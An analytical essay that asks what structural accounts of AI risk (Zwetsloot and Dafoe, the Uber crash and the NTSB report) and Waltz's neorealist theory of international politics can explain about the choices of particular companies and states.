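# Outcomes and Choices: What Structural Claims about AI Risk Can Say about Particular Developers and Governments

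## What is the difference between explaining an outcome and explaining a choice?

Structural AI risk is danger that arises because AI changes people's incentives, or because incentives shape how people build and use AI. It can arise without a malicious user or a malfunctioning machine. Researchers in AI governance use the idea to argue that competition between companies, or rivalry between states, can push careful and well-meaning people towards results that none of them wants. Political scientists have long disputed how much structural arguments of this kind can explain, chiefly in debates about Kenneth Waltz's theory that the distribution of power among states accounts for recurring patterns in world politics.

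Explaining why AI companies release models under time pressure is different from explaining why one company released a particular model this month. An explanation of the industry's behavior might cite the number of rivals, the money that flows to whoever is ahead, and the lack of any authority that could make all of them wait. Those conditions were also present last month, and they apply equally to competitors that released nothing. Explaining the one release would require something more, such as a finished training run, a funding round or an impatient chief executive. Claims about structural risk easily turn into claims about particular companies and governments, as when a writer argues that competition makes AI developers cut corners on safety and then expects one named developer to cut corners on its next model.

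A *theory of outcomes* explains what tends to result when many actors interact, such as an arms race or an industry-wide habit of short safety tests. No single actor need have chosen the outcome. A *theory of choices* explains what a particular actor does and why similarly placed actors differ. An *actor* is a state, government or company that makes decisions, and two actors are *similarly placed* when they face the same outside pressures with about the same power or market position. *Structure* means the features of a situation that all its actors face, such as the number of rivals, their relative power and the absence of an enforcer. *Actor-level factors* are causes inside an actor, such as its leadership, ideology, finances or internal politics.

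Comparing similarly placed companies gives a rough test of whether structure explains their behavior. If two companies in the same position behave alike, the position may be enough to explain what both do, but if they behave differently, structure cannot explain the difference because they share it.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, set out the structural view in a short essay for a policy audience, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They start from the two categories that most analysts were using, misuse and accident. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, for example by faking video for political disruption or turning a drone into a bomb. Accident covers systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, such as a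 self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on a single agent whose conduct should have been different. The remedy for misuse is then to change a bad person's motives or cut off their access, and the remedy for accidents is a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

Their example of what this leaves out is the outbreak of the First World War. European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis of defensive and uncertain decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as their designers intended.

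Zwetsloot and Dafoe then look at causation in both directions. In one direction, AI can change structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping a *second-strike capability*, meaning enough surviving weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. By improving how data is collected and processed, AI might let one state track another's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them first. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war, although the war itself might involve no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. A worry about cyber operations has the same form. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance.

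Structure can also change AI, or at least what people do with it. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car had detected her early enough to brake, and that engineers had switched off emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it had raised the risk of an accident.

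Both directions assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. They give no measurement to support the assumption and don't say which situations qualify, though models of AI races allow a numerical test. The assumption is most believable where others would act in the agent's place. If one of several equal competitors holds back a risky product and the rest sell it anyway, the public is hardly safer.

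### The fox and the rabbit

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel explained in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) why such cases call for different explanations at different levels. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the fox population is large. Another is that the rabbit passed within reach of a particular fox. The second explanation is far more detailed, but it is worse at explaining why the rabbit died rather than lived, because in a field full of foxes, a rabbit that escaped this one would probably have met another. However, the size of the population doesn't explain why this fox ate the rabbit at this moment, since there were just as many foxes an hour earlier.

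Whether more detail improves an explanation therefore depends on what the questioner wants to rule out. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015), the MIT philosopher Sally Haslanger develops the point with another of Garfinkel's examples, a class of fifty in which the instructor has decided in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. The grading rule explains why there is exactly one A, but to explain why Mary got it and Bob did not, one has to know that she wrote the best final exam.

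"Mary wrote an original and thoughtful exam" is also a poor explanation of her A, because several people could have written such exams and only one of them would have got an A under this rule. Mary got the A because her exam was better than everyone else's, and that mattered because of the rule. So structure helps explain an individual result by limiting what can happen and determining which differences between individuals matter, but it doesn't supply those differences. Likewise, if a market rewards only the leading AI developer, that could explain why developers watch each other so closely and why a small lag alarms them. Which developer leads would still depend on how they differ.

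Haslanger also separates a position from whoever occupies it. She imagines stuffing a treat into a ball and throwing the ball for her dog. The treat ends up in a gully because the ball rolled there. It would have ended up there whether it was bacon or beef, and even with a little more wind or spin on the throw. Explanations like this are stable because they still hold when small details change, unlike a detailed account of the treat's path. If a market confined a company as tightly as the ball confines the treat, we could predict the company's behavior from its position alone. Companies and governments have more room than that, though how much more is an empirical question and surely varies from case to case.

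The avalanche also illustrates a related distinction, which Haslanger takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A *triggering cause* makes a process happen now, while a *structuring cause* makes it this process rather than another. The steep slope is a structuring cause, and the skier's last turn is a triggering cause. Someone who asks "Why this month?" is asking for the trigger, which information about the slope can't provide.

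### One crash, two explanations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example concerns a risk that many states would share. The Uber crash is much harder to explain structurally because it was a single event at one company, and the information released since makes it even harder.

Their account of the motives matches a 2018 Business Insider investigation, which drew on internal documents and seven current and former employees. Some of what those employees described was common to the industry. The unit was under pressure to catch up with its rivals, and like other self-driving companies it judged progress by the miles a car drove without human help, which gave the people behind the wheel a reason not to take over. Much of the rest was specific to Uber. The unit's leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and they planned a demonstration ride for him.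 In November 2017 a product document set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous if the human operator was slow to take over. The claim that they also wanted a smoother ride rests on what insiders told reporters, and some of those insiders blamed poor communication between teams more than any conscious trade-off.

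The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after the essay appeared. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to wait another second before braking, because Uber worried about false alarms, and even then not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber's system also shut off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. So the essay's claim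 that the car saw her in time is only partly right, because Uber's software detected her early but did not recognise the emergency until very late.

The investigators named the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. They listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". That is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about looking only at the final step, but the actions and decisions Sumwalt had in mind were those of one organisation, which in his view had failed to put safety first.

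Weak oversight is a structural factor because it applied to every company testing cars in the state. The race for a working product is also structural. Together they might explain why companies that test self-driving cars on public roads take more risk than they otherwise would, but they do not explain why Uber's engineers disabled hard braking that November. The planned ride, the frightened managers and the missing safety staff are much better candidates, and all of these are actor-level factors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call both the career pressure and the market pressure "structural", which is reasonable if the agent is an engineer, because an employer's demands are part of an engineer's surroundings. If the agent is the company, those demands are actor-level factors.

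The unchanged-risk assumption also fits this death poorly. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. An attentive operator, or a different company decision about the braking system, would very likely have been enough to prevent her death. A defender of the structural view can answer that some other test car would have killed somebody sooner or later, as another fox would have caught the rabbit. That may be true, but it is a claim about the rate of such deaths across the industry, and a single crash is poor evidence for it.

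The assumption has since become a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its many co-authors, divides severe AI harms into misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The Uber death hardly fits this definition, although Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often mix the categories. The definition also requires anyone who calls a harm structural to show that no single change would have prevented it.

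Even where a structural claim explains an outcome, it does not by itself predict what a given actor will do. Suppose five developers are about level, and each would release a dangerous model within weeks of the others. One developer's restraint would then barely alter the risk, but that is true whether the developer releases or holds back. Predicting its choice requires a further claim about the developer, for example that its leaders believe restraint is futile and will not hold back for that reason. Leaders at a rival firm could share the belief and hold back anyway, because they don't want to be responsible for the harm or because they expect regulators to remember who waited.

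The number of competitors also matters. Garfinkel's rabbit was doomed because there were many foxes. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and some are ahead of others, so if the leader stopped, another might take some time to replace it.

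## What did Kenneth Waltz think a structural theory could explain?

World politics also has only a few leading competitors at any time, and the best-known attempt to explain it through structure is *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist. Waltz observed that monarchies, republics, fascist dictatorships and communist states had all armed themselves, allied against strong neighbours and gone to war in much the same ways. Ideology or type of government can't easily explain a pattern that persists when both change, so he looked for a cause in the situation that all states face. Political scientists call his theory *neorealism*, or structural realism.

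### Anarchy, relative power and survival

Courts and police have authority over the citizens and companies in a country, but no comparable authority exists over states. Waltz calls this condition *anarchy*. Under anarchy, a state that is attacked cannot count on anyone to rescue it and has to look after itself. Long periods of peace are still possible, so the word doesn't imply chaos.

Waltz also asks whether the members of a system do different jobs. Within a country they do, such as when a parliament legislates and an army fights. States all tax, make laws and defend territory, though some do it far better than others, so he sets this feature aside for international politics. That leaves relative power, meaning each state's population, territory, wealth and military strength compared with the rest. Because anarchy has been constant, structure in his theory changes only with the distribution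 of power, which he measures mostly by counting great powers. He argues, for example, that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, because each of the two knows which rival to watch and depends less on allies who might desert it.

The theory also depends on the assumption that each state is a single actor that wants to survive. Some states want much more, up to ruling all the others, but a state must survive to pursue any other aim. Waltz did not claim that this assumption describes governments accurately. A few states have given up their independence by merging with a neighbour, but the theory still works as long as enough of the others want to survive.

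Waltz deliberately left leaders, parties, ideologies and economic systems off this list, though he never held that they were unimportant. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) distinguishes a theory, which has to be sparse, from an analysis of a particular case, which should include whatever matters to the case. He writes that nobody believes an analysis of foreign policy can exclude what goes on inside states.

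### How a balance of power can form though nobody wants one

A *balance of power* here means a distribution of strength in which no state or coalition can dominate the others. Waltz treats it as a result that can come about whether or not anyone pursues it, whereas many older writers treated it as a policy that wise statesmen pursued.

Suppose four states have strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the strongest has grown quickly. The state with 30 doesn't know what its neighbour intends, and even a sincere promise of peace would give it little assurance, because the next government might break the promise and no court would enforce it. So the second state builds up its forces, looks for allies, or both. If the state with 20 joins the strongest, their side has 60 against 40 and will probably win, but afterwards nothing will stop the strongest from turning on its partner. If it joins the second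 state instead, their combined 50 is enough to make the strongest careful. For this reason, Waltz expects lesser states to join the weaker side when they are free to choose.

The strongest state has now lost its advantage, although nobody was trying to create equality. It wanted to dominate, or perhaps only to feel safe. The second state would have liked to be the strongest itself, and the third may have cared mainly about one border province. If their coalition went on to crush its opponent, the second state might become the new danger, and the third would have a reason to seek allies among the defeated. This pattern can repeat as long as states want to survive and no authority stands above them.

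Waltz contrasts this with the contest to lead a political party. Once one candidate is clearly winning, the others tend to support that candidate, because losing doesn't threaten their existence and they may get a share of the rewards. Politicians may be as ambitious as states, but their setting makes it fairly safe to join the winner.

Waltz's favourite evidence comes from cases in which states' internal politics gave them reason to act differently. France and Russia formalised an alliance in 1894 although France was a republic and Russia an autocracy, and Germany's growing power explains this much better than any sympathy between the two governments.

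Waltz predicts that states will restore a disrupted balance in one way or another, not that a balance will last. His theory doesn't predict which states will restore it. In the example, the second and third states would each prefer that the other contain the strongest, and either might wait. Something like this happened in the 1930s. As Germany rearmed, Britain and France hesitated, the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939, and the United States stayed out of the war until December 1941. A coalition large enough to defeat Germany did eventually form, as the theory would lead one to expect. But the theory could not be used to predict when the coalition would form or which states would join, and the coalition formed too late to prevent the conquest of Poland.

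This looseness makes the theory hard to test. If a balance may take years to return, and then only approximately, almost any distribution of power at a given moment is compatible with the theory, as Waltz conceded. Long stretches of history provide a somewhat better test, because a tendency should show up over time. The historian Paul Schroeder, who had written a major study of European politics between 1763 and 1848, argued that the historical record did not fit neorealism. In the exchange of letters between Elman and Schroeder (1995), the political scientist Colin Elman said the main achievement of Schroeder's work was its evidence that, in the aggregate, states do not balance and balances do not generally form. He considered this inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions.

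If Elman's reading is right, the problem for Waltz is serious. He can answer a complaint about one state's odd behaviour by pointing out that he never claimed to explain it, but that answer doesn't work here, because the formation of balances is an outcome his theory is supposed to explain. A structural theory that explains outcomes and not individual choices avoids some objections, but it can still be wrong about outcomes.

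### Selection and imitation

Waltz borrowed from economics one explanation of how structure brings about the behaviour it rewards. This is *selection*, the process by which actors who ignore outside pressure lose power or market share, or cease to exist. In a market, some owners might chase profit, some might follow family tradition and some might guess. If only those who happen to set sensible prices can cover their costs, the others close. After some years the survivors will look like careful profit-seekers, even if none of them ever made a calculation.

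The other answer is *imitation*, in which actors copy the practices of successful rivals. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned for war in peacetime. Waltz's other main example is the Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks despised traditional diplomacy when they came to power in 1917, and Leon Trotsky expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations as foreign minister and then close the ministry. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were at an international conference in Genoa, dressing and bargaining much like everyone else's. Waltz thought this happened because the Soviet Union was weak and surrounded by enemies, so it needed partners and had to behave in a way that other states would accept.

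Because of these two mechanisms, Waltz could say that his theory doesn't require every leader to be rational. If some states do well, others will copy them or fall behind, and either way successful practices spread.

One objection to this account is that too few states have died for selection to have much effect. Thousands of firms can enter a market, and the bad ones can fail within a few years, but there are fewer than two hundred recognised states today, and most of them will still exist in a generation.

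The strength of the objection depends on the period. In *State Death*, Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of invasion and occupation and found that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Many states disappeared in the nineteenth century, so selection had room to operate then, but few have disappeared since 1945. Fazal attributes the fate of states largely to political geography and to changing norms of conquest. A norm against conquest is neither anarchy nor a distribution of power, so the severity of selection has changed for a reason that Waltz's theory leaves out.

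The causes of state deaths also matter more than their number, because selection favours good practices only if states die because of what they do. Fazal's earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are particularly vulnerable. A buffer state might copy every successful practice and still disappear because of its location. That would be a structural explanation of its death in a broad sense, but other governments would learn little from it about which policies to adopt.

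Defining the contestants more broadly might reveal more cases of selection. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, writing about Douglas Lemke's recent book on state death, explains that Lemke also counts groups that hold territory without outside recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. By this count, which goes back to 1810, many more actors have been at risk of death. This helps Waltz's argument only a little, because his theory is mainly about great powers, which rarely disappear. The Soviet Union did, but it broke up in 1991 without being conquered.

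A better reply from Waltz's defenders is that selection can work without destroying states. Spain and the Netherlands dropped out of the first rank of powers centuries ago and still exist. A state that loses rank leaves the small group whose behaviour shapes the system, so the membership of that group might change in the way the theory requires. But this can take generations, so a government can misjudge its situation for its whole time in office and leave the consequences to its successors.

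Most of the short-run pressure on states must therefore come from imitation and the fear of what might happen. This is a problem for a theory that excludes what goes on inside states, because to copy a rival, leaders have to notice its success, identify the practice that caused it and be able to adopt that practice at home. Britain and the United States, for instance, did not adopt the Prussian staff system at the time. Waltz says this is because they stood outside the immediate area of competition, which is plausible given the English Channel and the Atlantic. But if the only evidence of weak pressure is that a state failed to imitate, the explanation is circular. One would need to measure the pressure separately, by looking at land borders and the armies across them, and then see whether imitation followed.

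### Markets with many sellers and markets with few

Waltz also took from economics his clearest account of how much structure can explain. In his 1979 book he compares the international system to a market. Buyers and sellers try only to do well for themselves, but their dealings create a market whose prices then constrain each of them. His comparison with two kinds of market, made in the book and sharpened in 1996, shows how tight that constraint can be.

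Under *perfect competition*, so many sellers offer the same product that none of them can affect the price. A wheat farmer who asks for more than the market price sells nothing, and one who produces at a higher cost than the price loses money and eventually goes out of business. Someone who knows the price and the costs of production can therefore work out what a farm will do without knowing anything about the farmer. If one producer finds a better method, the rest have to adopt it. Waltz concludes that in such an economy outcomes are determinate, we can predict behaviour precisely, and a separate theory of the firm is unnecessary.

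This no longer holds in an *oligopoly*, a market with few sellers. Waltz credits two 1933 books, by the economists Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson, with showing that firms' behaviour and market results are then *indeterminate*, meaning that the theory narrows the possible results but does not predict a single one.

In a made-up example, two companies sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to make. The price is 100 minus the total number of units on sale. The companies might fight a price war until the price equals the cost, each choose how much to sell while taking the other's output as given, or agree to act as a single monopolist and split the profit.

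| What the two companies do | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a price war down to cost | 10 | 0 |
| Choose their output separately | 40 | 900 |
| Agree to act as a monopolist | 55 | 1,012.50 |

The number of companies, their costs and the demand for the product are the same in every row, so we can't tell from the structure which row to expect. We can tell that a price of 80 is unlikely to last, because both companies could earn more by selling more, and that a price below 10 can't last, because both would lose money. We can also tell that the agreement will be under strain. Each company sells 22.5 units under the agreement, but if one secretly sells 33.75 instead, its profit rises to about 1,139 and its partner's falls to about 759. Whether the agreement breaks down next month depends on how patient the two companies are, whether they trust each other and how quickly they would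 discover cheating.

Adding sellers reduces the room for choice. When nine companies choose their output separately, the price falls to 19, much closer to cost. An agreement among nine companies is also harder to police than one between two.

An economist could narrow the range further by describing the market in more detail, for example by specifying whether companies can see each other's prices. Waltz's theory is likewise indeterminate partly because he includes little in structure beyond anarchy and the distribution of power. Geography and weapons technology are also external conditions that states face, and including them might narrow the range, as Fazal's buffer states suggest. Waltz is wary of such additions, arguing that a theory is not a collection of variables and that anyone who adds one has to show how it fits into a coherent whole. He objects especially to adding how threatening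 states are or what motivates them, because this would bring in causes from inside states.

Waltz says the right comparison for international politics is an oligopoly. There are only a few great powers, and each is big enough to change the situation it faces. It can switch allies, start an arms programme or propose a treaty, whereas a wheat farmer can only decide how much to plant. Economists who study oligopolies need a theory of the firm as well as a theory of the market, and by the same reasoning, explaining a state's decisions requires knowing about the state as well as the structure of the international system.

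### What state X did last Tuesday

Waltz states this limit explicitly in his 1979 book. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, quotes the main passage. In it, Waltz says that a theory of international politics can describe "the range of likely outcomes" of what states do, and how that range varies from one system to another. He says the theory can also identify the pressures on states, but leaves open how they will respond to them, and how well. He adds that behaviour becomes predictable to the extent that the system limits its members' freedom, as it does for the wheat farmer.

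Later in the book, Waltz writes that expecting the theory to explain why state X made a certain move last Tuesday would be like expecting the theory of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf. Gravity explains why the leaf ends up on the ground, but its path also depends on the wind and the leaf's shape. The comparison somewhat overstates the reliability of the theory of international politics, since leaves reach the ground far more reliably than balances of power form.

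In his 1986 reply to critics, quoted in Bradshaw's *Have Waltz's Critics Misunderstood His Theory of International Politics?*, Waltz wrote that structures "shape and shove" but "do not determine behaviours and outcomes". How strong a claim this leaves is open to interpretation. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Daniel Nexon, who wrote a reassessment of Waltz's book with Stacie Goddard, places balance-of-power theories on a scale. At the strong end, the pressure to balance prevents any state from ever dominating the system. At the weak end, the pressure matters but need not produce a balance. Nexon thinks Waltz's position is ambiguous but moderately strong, because Waltz accepts that states can ignore structural pressure but still expects an overall tendency towards balance.

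Waltz seems to go further when he says that his theory explains why similarly placed states behave similarly despite their internal differences, while a theory of foreign policy would explain why such states behave differently. Explaining similar behaviour sounds like explaining choices. It also seems to allow a prediction about a particular state, because if we know what one great power does, we should expect the same of another in the same position.

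The Cold War shows how far such a prediction goes. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite ideologies and economic systems, yet both built enormous nuclear arsenals, gathered allies and intervened in weaker countries. Their position as the only two great powers explains much of this similarity. But the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep its allies in line, while the United States let France leave NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Their shared position can't explain that difference, and the obvious place to look for an explanation is inside the two states. So Waltz predicts similar kinds of behaviour, such as arming and seeking allies, which leaves many particular decisions open.

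Elman proposed in 1996 that neorealists use their theories to explain foreign policy. Waltz replied that a theory like his can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures dominate the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

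## Can a structural theory also explain what a particular state does?

Waltz's "seldom" comes from his reply to Colin Elman's article *Horses for Courses* (1996) in the journal *Security Studies*. Neorealists often wrote about particular countries, and Elman asked why they should not derive those claims from their theory. He considered three ways of doing so: sharpening the theory's concepts, accepting predictions that hold more often than not, and adding a few facts about states' internal politics. The title comes from a saying that a horse suited to one racecourse may do badly on another. Waltz wrote in the same issue that his old horse, neorealism, "cannot run the course and will lose if it tries".

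### Elman's proposals and Waltz's answers

As an example of sharper concepts, Elman pointed to Stephen Walt's argument that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even if another state is stronger. After 1945 the United States was the stronger superpower, yet most of Western Europe joined it against the Soviet Union. Walt's argument explains this better than the idea that states oppose the greatest power. In his account, a state is more threatening if it is powerful, close, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. The Soviet Union was much closer to Western Europe than the United States was, and it had a large army in the middle of the continent.

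Waltz replied that neorealism had no special defect for Walt to repair, because theories in economics and the natural sciences also leave their terms loose, and researchers make the terms precise when they test or apply them. He also replied, as he did to any proposed cause from inside states, that adding it would produce a different theory. Intentions are such a cause, but distance and the capacity to attack are not. Even if Walt's theory is a different one, it need not be worse, since anyone who wants to predict alliances should prefer whichever theory predicts them better.

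Neorealists who settled for probable predictions could keep the theory as Waltz wrote it. They would predict that a state will balance against a stronger one, admit that domestic politics might lead it to do something else, and accept that some predictions would fail. Elman added that some neorealists, including Waltz, agree that internal factors matter but refuse to include them in their analysis. Waltz protested that there were no such neorealists. He repeated his distinction between a sparse theory and a full analysis of a case, and added that nobody can derive a prediction from a theory alone, because a prediction also requires information about the case and good judgement.

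This answers the accusation well, but it doesn't refute the proposal. An insurer estimating how likely a driver is to crash will ask about the car and the driver's record, but should still take into account that young drivers crash more often. Waltz doesn't explain why his theory couldn't affect an estimate of a state's behaviour in the same way.

Elman expected people to object that adding domestic variables would make the theory less simple and might stop it from being neorealist. They might also object that the change was what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a regressive problem shift, roughly a repair that protects a theory from contrary evidence without predicting anything new. Waltz wasn't worried about simplicity, since he judged theories by how much they explain, and he felt no obligation to follow Lakatos. He objected that nobody had worked out how to fit internal causes into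 the theory coherently, and he recommended keeping separate theories of internal and external politics until somebody did.

Rose reads Waltz as ruling out any theory of foreign policy, because foreign policy has both internal and external causes and so isn't an autonomous subject. Waltz's 1996 essay is less strict. In a footnote, he mentions his own book *Foreign Policy and Democratic Politics* (1967), which tried to explain why the United States and Britain perform differently in foreign policy. So he thought scholars could study the subject systematically, and his disagreement with Elman was largely about whether one theory should explain both international outcomes and the foreign policies of individual states. Elman replied briefly in *Cause, Effect, and Consistency* (1996).

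### What a tendency implies about one state

James Fearon, a political scientist who uses game theory to study war, pointed out in *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998) that Waltz had used the phrase "theory of foreign policy" in several senses. Whether Waltz was right to say that he didn't have one depends on which sense he meant.

Waltz sometimes seems to use "a theory of foreign policy" to mean a theory that could explain a particular decision in detail, such as state X's move last Tuesday. No theory in social science can do this, including neorealism and theories that start from domestic politics. Elsewhere he means a theory of why similarly placed states behave differently, which neorealism by definition can't provide. In the 1996 essay, he says that a theory of foreign policy must take the performance of governments as its subject, which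 suggests an account of how cabinets and ministries work. But people who want a theory of foreign policy often want only a theory that helps them judge what a given state will probably do.

Fearon argued that a theory of outcomes must give some help in explaining what particular states do. A balance of power forms when states arm themselves or make alliances. If balances tend to form, some states must tend to do these things, which is a reason to think a given state is more likely to do them. According to Rose, the political scientist Robert Powell had also questioned whether one can have a separate theory of international politics, since any such theory already contains substantial assumptions about what states want and how they behave.

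How much a structural prediction raises the probability that a particular state will act depends on how many states the predicted outcome requires. Suppose three states could oppose a rising power, any two of them would be enough, and a balance forms in 78 percent of such cases. On average, at least 1.56 states must join the coalition (two states in 78 percent of cases), so a state picked at random joins at least 52 percent of the time, which is useful but not very informative.

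If any one of ten states can bring about an outcome, and each acts in 30 percent of cases, independently of the others, at least one will act in about 97 percent. The outcome is almost certain, but the best prediction for any named state is that it will not act. When an outcome requires all ten states, a prediction of the outcome is also a prediction about each state. If a ban on a weapon collapses unless all ten respect it, and it survives in 97 percent of cases, then each state respects it in at least 97 percent.

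Fearon is therefore right that a tendency provides information about individual states, though sometimes very little. Balancing lies between the extremes, because containing a great power usually takes several states but not all of them. The percentages are also averages, so in the example with three states, the same two might do all the balancing while the third always stays out. The third state's position might explain this, for example if it lies across an ocean. Otherwise, one would have to look for a cause inside it.

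Fearon also distinguished two definitions of a *systemic theory*, meaning a theory that explains foreign policy by the international system. Under the looser definition, the theory treats each state as a single rational actor that considers what other states are likely to do, and the explanation can mention states' different goals. The stricter definition adds that the explanation can't rely on attributes of particular states other than their relative power.

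Whether domestic politics "matters" depends on the definition. In one sense, it matters when internal conflict or bargaining leads a state to a policy that is worse for it than the one a single rational decision-maker would have chosen. In a broader sense, it also matters when states choose differently because their political institutions, cultures, economies or leaders' goals differ.

For example, a historian might explain German expansion in the 1930s by Hitler's ambitions and his correct judgement that Britain and France would hesitate. This explanation is systemic by the looser definition, since it describes a state with certain goals anticipating how others will behave, but partly domestic by the stricter one, because Hitler's ambitions were peculiar to Germany. Two scholars could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the system explains them. The stricter definition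 is closer to what Waltz meant by structure, and it is the one to use for asking whether a state's situation alone is enough to predict what the state will do.

### Offensive and defensive realism

Some realists think a state's situation is usually enough to explain what it does. John Mearsheimer is the best known of them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he presented his theory, *offensive realism*, as an explanation of both international outcomes and the foreign policies of great powers. In Rose's summary, offensive realists believe that security is scarce, except where there are only two great powers or nuclear weapons deter attack, so states seek as large an advantage over their rivals as they can get. They think even a state that starts with purely defensive motives will sometimes act aggressively.

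Mearsheimer can claim to explain more than Waltz because he assumes more. Waltz relied on selection and imitation, so his theory allows some governments to act foolishly for long periods. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers are rational, that they all have some ability to attack, and that none of them can be certain of the others' intentions. He concludes that they will look for opportunities to gain power and take them when the benefits outweigh the costs and risks. One could then predict what a great power will do mainly from its relative strength and its surroundings. Mearsheimer wrote that it makes no difference to his theory whether Bismarck, Kaiser Wilhelm or Hitler led Germany in 1905, because what matters is how much power Germany had.

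The year 1905 is difficult for his theory. Russia, France's ally, had just lost a war against Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany had an unusually good opportunity to defeat France. Germany provoked a diplomatic crisis over Morocco but didn't attack. It went to war in 1914, after Russia had recovered much of its strength. If relative power were the main cause, a German attack would have been more likely in 1905 than in 1914.

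*Defensive realists* have the opposite difficulty. They believe that security is often plentiful and that states can usually wait for a threat to appear before balancing against it. They would expect the peace of 1905 but need an additional explanation for the war of 1914. According to Rose, they believe that the system itself sometimes encourages aggression, chiefly when military technology favours striking first, and they explain other aggression by causes inside states.

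The defensive realist Stephen Van Evera argued that states are seldom as insecure as they think, and that a false belief that security was scarce had been a chief source of insecurity in Europe since medieval times. Rose reports the objection to this approach that there is little point in building a theory on states' search for security if states are usually wrong about how secure they are.

Offensive and defensive realists both begin with rational states that want security and have no authority above them, but they disagree about whether expansion makes such states more secure. They would have advised the German government of 1905 differently and expected it to act differently. Anyone who claims that a state's position dictated its policy must therefore show which policy that position rewarded.

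### Neoclassical realism

In 1998 Rose gave the name *neoclassical realism* to the work of several scholars who start from a state's relative power and then examine how its leaders and institutions influence the effects of that power. In the long run, power shapes the scope and ambition of a country's foreign policy. In the short run, policy also depends on how leaders perceive their country's power and how much of its wealth their government can use.

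One of the books Rose reviewed was Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998), about the rise of the United States. By the 1880s the country had one of the world's largest economies, yet it had a small army and acquired little territory overseas until 1898. Some leaders wanted more territory. President Grant, for example, tried to annex the Dominican Republic, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1870. Zakaria argues that the central government was too weak for presidents to turn the country's wealth into influence abroad until the executive branch grew stronger late in the century.

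Leaders' perceptions could also lag behind changes in power. Rose reports Zakaria's finding that American leaders revised their view of the country's strength suddenly, after crises and wars, instead of gradually as the statistics changed. Thomas Christensen, another of the scholars, found that something similar happened in 1947, when the Truman administration realised how far Britain had declined and began actively to contain the Soviet Union.

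These ideas lead to predictions that a purely structural theory would not make. Two countries with similar resources but different state institutions should behave differently, and foreign policy should respond to changes in power late and unevenly. Rose adds that outside pressure may be easier to see in the broad direction of a country's policy than in its particular decisions, because the pressure limits a government's options without forcing it to pick any one of them.

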